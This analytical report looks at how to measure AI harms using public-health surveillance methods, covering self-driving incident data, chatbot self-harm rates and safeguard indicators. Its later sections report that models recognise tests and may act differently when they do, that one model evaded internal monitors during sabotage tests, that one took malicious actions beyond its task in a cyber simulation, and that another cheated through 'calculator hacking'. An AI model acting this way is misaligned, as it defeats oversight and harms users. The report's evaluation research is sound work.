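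This design has not yet produced results from any population. It also applies only where there is an established body of evidence, a policy to follow and an accountable reviewer. Hospitals, banks and courts may meet these conditions, but a teenager talking to a chatbot has none of these safeguards. The data fields describe bad advice, but the proposal does not yet link that advice to what happened to patients or borrowers.

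Override counts can mislead because they depend on the reviewers. Suppose two hospitals each receive 10,000 recommendations from the same model, of which 500 are wrong. If doctors at the first hospital catch 80% of the errors, it will record 400 justified overrides. If doctors at the second are rushed and catch only 30%, it will record 150 and appear to have the better AI, even though 350 errors reach patients. Having outside experts check a random sample of accepted recommendations at each hospital would reveal the difference.

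### News compared with collision reports

Self-driving cars allow a direct test of how much news-based data can reveal, because California has a much better source. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires every company testing such cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage annually, with penalties for noncompliance. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database in April 2026.

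They wanted to know whether the news could at least show what stage a harm had reached. They define six phases:

- **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened.
- **Rare occurrence:** incidents are sporadic and few for the amount of use.
- **Rapid expansion, unmitigated:** incidents grow faster than use.
- **Endemic, unmitigated:** the rate has settled at a high level.
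- **Endemic, mitigated:** incidents continue, but safeguards have made them less frequent and less severe.
- **Rare, mitigated:** incidents are few and mild because controls work.

A harm can move back to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working. The phases are meant to help a regulator allocate staff. It would do little more than monitor a rare harm, but would immediately investigate one in rapid expansion.

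The database contained 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, drawn from 565 reports. The researchers assigned each month a phase based on how its incident count compared with the average and on the three-month trend. They did the same with the DMV's collision data for the months both series covered. The two sets of phases would mostly match if the news were a good guide to collisions.

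They hardly matched at all. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, which means that the news count accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in collisions. Allowing for slow reporting did not help much, since the best correlation at any delay of up to six months was 0.199 and was not statistically significant. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore:

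κ = (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.056/0.903 ≈ 0.062

Much of the disagreement arises because the news database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months that the study gives for the overlap, which put those months in the first phase. The study reports at least one DMV collision in every month (though it also gives the monthly range as 0 to 22), so the two sources could not agree in those 46 months. They agreed in 13 of the other 39.

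The study also has an error in its dates, because the overlap it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, is 74 months, not 85. If the extra 11 months came after the news data ended and the researchers filled them with zeros, they unfairly lowered the agreement. Without them, observed agreement would rise to 13/74, or 17.6%, and chance agreement to roughly 11.1% if the DMV's mix of phases stayed the same. Kappa would then be about 0.07, so the conclusion would still hold.

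A fairer objection is that the two sources count different things. The 75 incidents come from several states and include one about a navigation app during a wildfire and another about allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software. The DMV would have no record of most of them even if journalists covered every collision in California, so part of the low correlation reflects different case definitions. The database is still a poor measure of collisions, but a catalogue with a narrower definition might do somewhat better.

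The researchers also used an algorithm to find the months when the typical level of each series changed. It found five in the DMV data and three in the news data, and only two coincided. The news can be badly misleading, as it was after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023 and the company suspended its operations. Cruise's collisions in the DMV data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the months after the suspension looked slightly worse in the news database than those before, because so many journalists were writing about Cruise.

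From December 2020 to November 2024, the database had 39 incidents and the mileage reports recorded 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate appeared to fall by 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues take this to suggest that more driving, rather than greater danger, explains the number of incidents. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If there were no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. Over four years, the decline would amount to about 1.1 incidents per million miles, so the data can't distinguish a very large improvement from none. The rate also includes incidents outside California but only miles driven within it.

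### Deepfakes and a weak denominator

Deepfakes, which are fake video, images or audio made with AI, have no equivalent of the DMV. When Abraham and colleagues applied the same approach to 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025, they replaced miles driven with stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and mark projects they like. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months, and adjusted for the number of Google searches for "deepfake".

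The researchers found a single lasting change, in March 2022, after which the adjusted risk stayed above its earlier level for 43 months. Under their six-phase rules, this phase would be "endemic and mitigated", but they called it "endemic and unmitigated" because no policy had been shown to reduce the risk. They link the change to the release of tools such as Roop, but elsewhere in the paper they say Roop triggered a viral explosion in 2023.

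Stars are a poor measure of exposure. A programmer can star a tool and never use it, and a criminal gang can make thousands of videos with a commercial service that has no stars. From February to September 2025 the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period, but the star-adjusted risk was back near its long-run average because the number of stars had multiplied too. The researchers say they can't tell whether the danger had eased. They checked that their main finding holds when stars lose weight faster, but this doesn't test whether stars are related to use.

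Their evidence on policies is weaker still. They report that risk fell significantly in the three months after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020, compared with the three months before. The database was then gaining only 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so the comparison is based on one or two incidents.

### Would a panel of experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues accept that their statistics can't identify phases from news data alone. They conclude that panels of experts should declare the phase, based on the incidents, the statistics and their knowledge of the industry, much as health agencies did with incomplete data during the COVID-19 pandemic. There is clearly demand for such declarations. Four days after a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model", the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found it on an industrial scale.

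The evidence that experts would do better is the researchers' own reading of the self-driving incidents. They set aside the Tesla cases, where a human was supervising, concentrated on California, and picked out three events: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. In the abstract for a 2026 conference, Abraham and colleagues state that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss". The first event came before the DMV comparison begins, so only the other two dates can be checked against it.

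| Turning point in DMV data | Algorithm on news data | Researchers' reading of the news |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Missed | Missed |
| February 2021 | February 2021 | Missed |
| December 2021 | Missed | June 2022, six months late |
| August 2023 | Missed | October 2023, two months late |
| November 2024 | November 2024 | Missed |

The researchers and the algorithm each found two of the five changes, with no overlap. The algorithm's dates were exact.

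A match within six months is also easy to get by luck. Of the 74 months from January 2019 to February 2025, 56 are within six months of one of the five turning points. A randomly chosen month would therefore match 76% of the time, and two randomly chosen months would both match 57% of the time ((56/74)²).

When the researchers ran the algorithm on Cruise's collisions alone, it found a break at the October 2023 suspension. They also understood that the suspension meant fewer cars on the road, even though the news count went up. Human readers have a real advantage here, which probably extends to other fields where a few well-known companies run everything. But the researchers knew Cruise's history and had the DMV data in the same paper, so their reading shows only that the explanation makes sense in hindsight. By their own account, their reading also identified changes in how many cars were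 on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

A better test would recruit several panels with no part in the study to read the news entries for the coming year. Each quarter, before seeing the DMV's figures, the panels would record whether collisions in California had risen or fallen. The organisers would decide in advance how close a date had to be to count as a match, and would compare the panels with the algorithm and with one another. If two panels read the same articles and declared different phases, a regulator would have little reason to act on either result.

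## How can a count of harms be turned into a rate?

The formula from the invented town of 1,000 children also shows why a count of AI incidents can mislead:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting rate

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations in its first year, 50 in every million lead to harm, and 2% of those harms reach a public database. In the second year it has 25 million conversations. Its developer has improved the safeguards, so only 30 in every million lead to harm, but a widely publicized lawsuit has raised the reporting rate to 4%.

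first year: 10 million × 50 per million × 2% = 500 × 2% = 10 reports

second year: 25 million × 30 per million × 4% = 750 × 4% = 30 reports

Reports have tripled and the number of people harmed has risen from 500 to 750, although the rate of harm per conversation has fallen by 40%. A regulator would need the rate to judge whether the safeguards are improving, and the total to know how many people need help.

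The harms and the exposure must also come from the same period, which is difficult when reports arrive late. The average reporting delay was 170 days for the self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied. If use of a product triples every year, it grows by about two-thirds in that time (3^(170/365) ≈ 1.67). Dividing this month's reports by this month's use would then give a rate about 40% too low.

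### Who knows how much people use AI?

A state health department can get its denominator from the education department, which knows how many third-graders each school has. Nobody outside the AI companies has an equivalent count of users or conversations.

Companies publish some figures, but usually not the ones a rate requires. In February, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). By November the figure was 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. These totals don't show how many conversations people had or what they discussed. Adding up 52 weekly totals also wouldn't give the number of people who used ChatGPT in a year, because most users return and would be counted more than once.

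OpenAI also releases data for researchers. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person and shows Japan rising from 43rd to 35th in one quarter. But the ranking doesn't give the number of messages, and excludes business accounts, education accounts and the coding product Codex.

Web traffic is a common substitute. The research organisation Epoch AI found that visits to ChatGPT's website grew about 1.5 times between November 2024 and November 2025, while weekly users grew about three times. The traffic data don't cover the phone app, which may explain the gap. If harms had also tripled, an analyst who divided them by web visits would have wrongly concluded that the rate of harm had doubled.

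### A framework for incomplete data

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for comparing two periods when the data are this poor. The analyst starts by writing a monitoring question with four parts, which form the acronym SORT:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk.
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm.
- **Risk event:** the harm to count.
- **Timeframe:** the period of observation.

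The question then has the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" This makes the analyst choose a denominator before looking for data. Two questions about suicide need different denominators if one covers teenagers who use companion chatbots and the other covers all conversations.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using the highest of four tiers that the evidence allows. Tier 1 is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. Tier 2 combines partial sources, such as a census and a survey. If neither is possible, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range (Tier 3). If the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate (Tier 4). Incident databases mainly provide a minimum, since the true number of harms should be at least the number on record.

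Finally, the analyst classifies the change between the two periods:

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating: keep monitoring closely | Escalating: act urgently |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding: continue the current strategy | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |

These labels describe direction, not size. A harm can be "mitigating" while the number of victims grows, as in the example at the start of this section.

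The option to abstain is a strength. Three of the study's five worked examples end without a classification: AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes. For the scams, the FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, of which about 4,400 mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a public agency or consumer bureau, and nobody knows how many people the scammers approached. The researchers suspected that attempts were growing faster than losses but did not report this as a finding.

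A rate was much easier to calculate for self-driving cars, because US companies must report certain crashes. The study estimates that incidents fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025. The researchers still had to estimate the 2025 mileage, partly from milestones that the robotaxi company Waymo had announced.

### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

The study's main example is the number of conversations each year in which a US user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages those thoughts or that behaviour, or fails to discourage them. A "harm" here is a bad response, whether or not the user was later hurt.

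No source counts these conversations, so the researchers built a Tier 2 estimate. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, took the 18% who were in the United States, and divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots to include its competitors:

January 2024: 140 million × 0.18 / 0.75 ≈ 34 million US weekly users

December 2025: 850 million × 0.18 / 0.63 ≈ 243 million US weekly users

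(The study gives the final share only as roughly 60%, but 63% reproduces its total.)

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to every chatbot and every month, counting one conversation per user per week. That gives about 51,000 such conversations a week at the start of 2024 and about 365,000 at the end of 2025.

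They then multiplied by their estimates of ChatGPT's undesired responses, which fell during 2025 from 60% to 20% and then 8%. The yearly totals are:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The paper gives the last change as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but 3/1.7 is 1.76, which would mean that the average conversation had become more dangerous. The correct fraction is 1.7/3, or about 0.57 (0.56 from the totals in the table). Harm per exposure therefore fell by about 44%, and the classification is "mitigating".

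The AI Incident Database would have given a very different impression, because its count of matching harms rose about 5,000-fold from two in 2024. The two general entries described earlier account for almost all of that increase.

### What the weights mean

Mengesha and colleagues also calculate how firmly the estimates support the classification. They assume that each harm total is probably within a factor of 2 of the truth, and each exposure total within a factor of 1.5. For 2024, that puts harm between 1.2 and 4.8 million conversations. They use a computer to repeatedly draw four values from these ranges and classify each set, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat.

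Recalculated from the rounded totals, the draws are about 82.3% mitigating, 13.6% escalating and 4.1% flat. The method gives any classification less weight when the draws disagree about direction. The gap between the mitigating and escalating draws is about 69 percentage points, so the method divides only 69% of the weight between those two trajectories, in proportion to their draws. Mitigating gets 59%, escalating gets 10%, and the other 31% becomes unclassifiable. These figures are close to the published weights of 58.6%, 9.8% and 31.6%, so the misprinted fraction did not affect the classification.

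The method is not precise enough to justify the decimal places, because the factors of 2 and 1.5 are rough judgements. If the factor for harm were 3 instead of 2, the weights would be about 39% mitigating, 12% escalating and 49% unclassifiable.

### How much depends on OpenAI?

The finding that conversations became safer depends almost entirely on OpenAI's measurements of its own responses. If the true share of users with suicidal conversations were 0.3% instead of 0.15% in both years, harm and exposure would both double and the rate would not change. The 60% for 2024 is the same figure the researchers entered. The 33% for 2025 averages the three later figures, giving more weight to the months when more people used chatbots.

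Those figures are a weak basis for a rate. They come from tests of difficult conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad responses. Mengesha and colleagues applied the error rates to ordinary use, although OpenAI warns that they "are not representative of average production traffic".

OpenAI's other results also suggest a smaller improvement. A fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but clinicians who compared responses from the updated GPT-5 with those from GPT-4o, the earlier default model, found only 52% fewer undesired answers. Applying that reduction to the 60% gives about 29%. If this lower rate had begun in August 2025 and use had grown steadily through the year, the average for 2025 would be about 43%. Harm per exposure would then have fallen by 29% instead of 44%, and "unclassifiable" would have the largest weight, at about 56%. OpenAI also estimates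 that noncompliant responses in actual use fell by 65% after its safeguards and model update, so the conversations probably did become safer, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

The 0.15% estimate covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but the monitoring question also includes suicidal thoughts without a plan and self-harm without any wish to die. The researchers also applied this October 2025 estimate to users as far back as January 2024.

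Detection is difficult because these conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose this is exactly right, and a detector catches 90% of such messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million messages, it would flag 450 of the 500 relevant ones and about 1,000 irrelevant ones. The apparent share would be 0.145%, nearly three times the true one. If engineers then halved the false alarms, the apparent share would fall by a third without any change in what users wrote. OpenAI can correct for such errors by checking samples by hand, but its post does not give the detector's error rates. OpenAI also warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

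### Extending the figures to other companies

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that errors in applying OpenAI's figures to other chatbots matter more as ChatGPT's share shrinks. That share may be smaller than web traffic suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in 2026, while Google Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%.

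Using 45.3% in the calculation for December 2025 would give 338 million US weekly users, roughly the country's whole population. Even the published 243 million is close to the 249 million American adults who use the internet. The figures are probably this high because people who use both ChatGPT and Gemini are counted twice. Double counting matters less for a count of conversations than for a count of people, but the denominator is still rough.

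Users also differ between products. Character.AI had 45 million monthly users in 2025 and is popular with teenagers, who are involved in most of the well-known suicide cases. There is little reason to expect that exactly 0.15% of its users have suicidal conversations each week, or that its characters respond as ChatGPT does.

Other companies' figures don't supply the missing rate. Anthropic's December 2025 post gives test results for its Claude models, but not the share of Claude users who have conversations like those tested. The models responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages with a clear risk. In longer test conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%. Opus 4.5 scored 91% when it took over real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. The updated GPT-5 also scored 91%, but on OpenAI's own test, which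 used different tasks and rules.

### More users, but no new rate

Total harm rose between 2024 and 2025 even though the estimated rate fell, but the yearly totals hide a decline in the second half of 2025. The study's inputs imply about 31,000 undesired conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%). If US use grew steadily during 2025, the number would have reached about 150,000 a week in July and fallen back to about 29,000 by December (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect changes within a period. A monthly series would be much more useful here, provided that the response rates were sound.

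OpenAI's February 2026 update describes new tests that simulate long conversations but gives no new estimate of how many users discuss suicide. If the share were still 0.15% in November, when ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 1.8 million of them would have discussed suicide each week. But the share could have changed considerably since October 2025, as ChatGPT has gained hundreds of millions of users.

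Newer research also suggests that the result depends on what counts as a good response. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports findings that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. Reporting rates may be changing too. According to OpenAI's update, lawyers plan to file more cases over ChatGPT and mental health. New lawsuits about earlier events could raise the incident count for 2026 even if fewer users come to harm.

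### Sampling conversations as states sample schools

A sounder approach would be to draw conversations at random from several companies and have trained reviewers score them all by the same written rule. This has some support among the people who would have to take part. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) describes a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held in March 2026 with AI companies, clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. Participants broadly agreed that it was not enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rules. They also discussed having a trusted third party store sensitive conversations for research.

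The sample would have to come from a complete list of conversations. A dental survey can use an education department's list of schools, which exists independently of the survey, but only the company has a list of its conversations. Each company could first finalize a coded list of every conversation in a chosen week, and an outside body would then pick entries at random. A company that knew the selection before finalizing the list could remove embarrassing conversations. Auditors would also have to check that the list was complete.

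States can screen children without knowing in advance who has decay, because about one child in six has untreated decay. Conversations about suicide are far rarer. If one conversation in 2,000 is about suicide, reviewers would have to read about 2 million to find 1,000.

Sampling in two layers would reduce the work. Suppose that a company has 100 million conversations in the chosen week, and that an automated detector flags 200,000 of them. Reviewers read one in 50 of the flagged conversations, or 4,000, and find that 1,000 are relevant. They also read 10,000 of the 99.8 million others and find one that the detector missed. Each conversation receives a weight, as each child does in a school survey:

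flagged: 1,000 × 50 = 50,000

not flagged: 1 × 9,980 = 9,980

The estimate is about 60,000 relevant conversations. The single missed conversation represents almost 10,000 others, so the number missed could plausibly be from a few hundred to about 56,000. Reviewers could narrow this range by reading more of the conversations the detector nearly flagged. Without the second layer, a company with a poor detector would appear to have few users in distress.

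A sample of 1,000 relevant flagged conversations from each company would be enough for a useful comparison. If 20% had a bad response and the design effect were 2, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points for each company and about 5 points for the difference between two companies. But reading 14,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take over 2,300 hours, while screening 3,000 children at a minute each takes 50 hours.

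Reviewers would also need a shared definition of a bad response. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, and company policies differ. Saltz and Leibowicz report that Gemini may redirect a user at high risk to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. They also cite a list of safe behaviours by Santos and colleagues that includes inviting the user to keep talking. A reply that only redirects the user could therefore be acceptable under Gemini's policy but count as bad under that list. Reviewers at every company should train on the same transcripts, as dental screeners train on the same children. They should also score some of the same transcripts during the survey to show whether their standards have drifted.

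Reviewers should read whole conversations, because safeguards often weaken as a conversation gets longer. They would still miss a harmful pattern spread over months. Sampling accounts instead of conversations could reveal it, but reviewers would then see much more of each person's life.

Privacy is the hardest part. Parents can refuse a dental screening, and users should be able to refuse to be included. But if companies included only people who had actively agreed, many of those in crisis would probably be missing. A notice with an easy way to opt out would be closer to passive consent, which ASTDD prefers where the law allows it. Companies should publish the share of users who opt out, as CDC publishes response rates.

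Names and other identifying details should be removed before anyone reads a conversation. Reviewers could work on the company's secure computers and take away only totals, much as states send ASTDD statewide figures and keep the children's records. The results should leave out small groups, and the rules should bar any use of the conversations for advertising or policing. A third party with its own copies could rescore old conversations when the definition changed, but a leak would expose some of the most private things people write. Automated scoring could reduce how much humans read. Anthropic has used Clio, an analysis tool with several layers of privacy protection, to study emotional conversations with Claude. Human reviewers would still need to check a random sample of the automated scores at each company.

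Under these safeguards, a reviewer reads an anonymous conversation weeks later and can't help the person who wrote it, whereas a dental screener who finds a child in urgent need can tell the school that day. The survey would measure how often chatbots respond badly to people in distress. Estimating the resulting injuries would take a separate study of volunteers who let researchers link their conversations to medical records.

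## Can safeguards be tracked the way dental visits and fluoridated water are?

Reading thousands of conversations would measure bad responses directly, but it would be slow and expensive. Health departments face a similar problem when examining teeth, so NOHSS also tracks care and prevention. Phipps and colleagues sort the 2012 indicators into outcomes, such as decay and tooth loss; access to care, such as dental visits and sealants; and intervention strategies, chiefly water fluoridation.

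### The Water Fluoridation Reporting System

Before 2000, occasional reports on fluoridation relied on mailed surveys. In January 2000, CDC replaced the surveys with the Water Fluoridation Reporting System, an online database it had built on records from the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates drinking water. States enter their own data, some as often as daily and others only once a year. The first report with figures for each state came out in early 2002.

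Malvitz and colleagues say the data are mainly used to measure states' progress towards a national goal and to choose the winners of annual awards for running fluoridation well. Only 36 states had made their entries public by 2009, and some of the others may have had trouble getting approval to use the system fully.

The fluoridation indicator covers only people on public water supplies, so it leaves out anyone with a private well. Suppose 2 million of a state's 10 million residents use wells, and 6 million of the other 8 million receive fluoridated water. The indicator is 75%, but only 60% of all residents have fluoridated tap water if none of the wells contains enough natural fluoride. An AI company's coverage figure would have a similar gap if it left out people who use the company's model through another company's product.

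### Why count services at all?

Service measures are cheap to collect because someone usually keeps the records already. They also reveal problems quickly and make clear who can fix them. If a town's water has too little fluoride, the operator can correct the dose that week, whereas a rise in decay would take years to appear and could have many causes. Figures on visits can also help a state decide where to spend money. Phipps and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of adults with incomes below $15,000 had seen a dentist in the past year, compared with 81% of those with incomes of at least $50,000.

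Dental visits are an imperfect measure of oral health because some people go only when a tooth hurts, and some leave with a treatment plan they can't afford. The value of tracking any service depends on how reliably the service prevents harm, so fluoridation is a better proxy for oral health than most AI safeguards would be for safety.

### Four possible indicators for AI

The four indicators below are illustrations and don't come from any regulator or standard.

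| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral | Users in a month whose chatbot offers working crisis contacts for their country and language | All chatbot users that month | Developers, and deployers that build chatbots on their models |
| Working monitoring | High-risk deployments whose monitoring caught a deliberately planted fault in the past three months | All high-risk deployments | Deployers; a regulator, if it keeps a register |
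| Time to fix | Confirmed faults with a verified fix within 30 days of the first report | All confirmed faults first reported at least 30 days ago, including those still open | Developers and deployers; whoever reported the fault |
| Outdated versions | Users in a month whose model version has a serious known fault that a newer version fixed at least 30 days earlier | All users that month | Developers and deployers for hosted models; nobody for models people run on their own computers |

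Repair rates have to include open faults in the denominator. If a company fixes four faults in five days each and leaves six open for months, its average repair time is five days, but it has fixed only 40% of the faults within 30 days.

Outsiders can date some of these events. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of OpenAI's model that, with a separate layer of biological safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated configurations on November 6. OpenAI also supplied a variant that refused every request on the same task. If it was among the November 6 configurations, the repair took about a week. Passing a retest on the same task is weak evidence of a fix, though, because the model may still fail on other kinds of requests.

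"Outdated" has to mean having a known fault, since newer models can be worse in some respects. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists regressions in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards, among the highlights of OpenAI's safety report on those models. OpenAI responded by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests.

Coverage also doesn't show how much a safeguard helps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of models on workplace tasks with and without a policy telling them when to ask for the user's approval. The policy cut bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. If every user of both models had the policy, coverage would be 100% for both, even though the drop in percentage points was 27 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol.

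The same is true of monitoring. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model works with tools, but when testers told the model to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. The indicator above therefore counts a deployment only if its monitoring catches a planted fault.

### What the rules require

European law already includes a duty similar to the second indicator. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after they go on the market. Measure 3.5 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show compliance, covers monitoring of the most capable general-purpose models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both call for companies to collect and analyse relevant data without specifying how to analyse it.

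Two suppliers of hiring software could therefore both comply while one counts complaints and the other checks a random sample of rejected applicants. Their results would be no more comparable than states' dental figures were before the Basic Screening Survey. A regulator could report that every supplier had a monitoring plan and still not know which product was safer. Like the founders of NOHSS, the regulator would need to choose a few measures and set a standard method for each.

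Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of capability. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so it needed safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI paused internal work that lacked the required safeguards until they were in place. A regulator could track the share of a model's use that has every required safeguard. However, each company writes its own framework, so 100% at one could mean less protection than 90% at another.

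### When the model recognises the test

Finding out whether a safeguard works requires testing it, but an AI model may respond differently if it detects signs of a test. Researchers call the ability to detect these signs evaluation awareness. Dental screening doesn't have this problem, because a cavity is the same whether or not the child knows about the screening.

Models' ability to recognize tests is growing. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, according to highlights listed by Mowshowitz. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test, and scored the transcript by the share of answers identifying it as a test.

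The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family of closed models the newest did best. The models were asked to make this distinction, so the results don't show how often they consider it unprompted.

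Developers usually look in a model's written reasoning for unprompted remarks that it is being tested. This gives only a minimum estimate of test awareness, since a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

Recognition matters for surveillance only if it changes behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity linked to awareness and the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed too. The effect on an indicator could be large. Suppose that a chatbot refers people in crisis to help in 98% of the conversations it takes for tests and 80% of those it takes for real. It recognises 70% of tests, and mistakes 1% of real conversations for tests:

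test score = 0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 80% = 92.6%

rate in real use = 0.01 × 98% + 0.99 × 80% ≈ 80.2%

If the next version recognises 90% of tests but otherwise behaves the same way, its test score rises to 96.2% even though users get the same service. A health department using an indicator like this would report an improvement that had not happened.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that benchmark scores can become "optimistic upper bounds" on safety for this reason. Scores can also understate safety, because a model may behave worse when it thinks nothing is real. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation. In 60 of 499 runs, the model took malicious actions outside the task, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled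 out internet access more explicitly.

The model often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nobody can be hurt, the test exaggerates the danger. That possibility isn't very reassuring, since models from other companies have wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before overstepping their limits.

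The size and even the direction of the error are therefore hard to know from a test score alone. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because its outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested.

### Does sampling real use solve the problem?

Scoring a random sample of real conversations, instead of relying on artificial tests, answers the objection well for common situations because there is no test for the model to recognise. A model may still sometimes suspect that it is being tested, but signs of this appeared in only 0.76% of cases in OpenAI's internal coding traffic.

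Real conversations with a model can be sampled only after its release, however, when a faulty safeguard may already have failed people. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a method at OpenAI for estimating failure rates earlier. They took real ChatGPT conversations with the identifying details removed, cut each off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They compared its rate of bad replies with the rate after the model's release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

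Signs of awareness were about as rare in these replays as in real use, and much rarer than in traditional tests. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half after release, the replays had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types where OpenAI also had deliberately difficult prompts, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

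The estimates of actual rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

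The sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may well choose a temporary chat for the subjects they find hardest to discuss, so a crisis referral indicator based on this sample could miss many of the users referrals are meant to protect.

Replays work less well when a model acts as an agent, because someone has to simulate the files and tools it uses. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rates are well above the 0.76% in the original traffic, although several different models had produced that traffic. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real record from pairs of real and replayed ones, it chose the replay 42.6% of the time, while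 a perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra had 34 serious flags, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. Among tasks where neither model showed signs of awareness, it had about 57% fewer. Those tasks may still include some where a model was aware but its written reasoning didn't show it.

Developers can at least measure how recognisable their tests are. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentioned being tested during safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, where the model sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting one. Companies could publish both rates beside every safeguard score. A large gap would be a good reason to distrust the score, though a small gap would not prove it accurate.

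Outsiders can also run replays without a company's private logs. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, gave weaker but informative forecasts. An independent body could use WildChat to compare several companies' models on the same conversations if it had access to the models before release.

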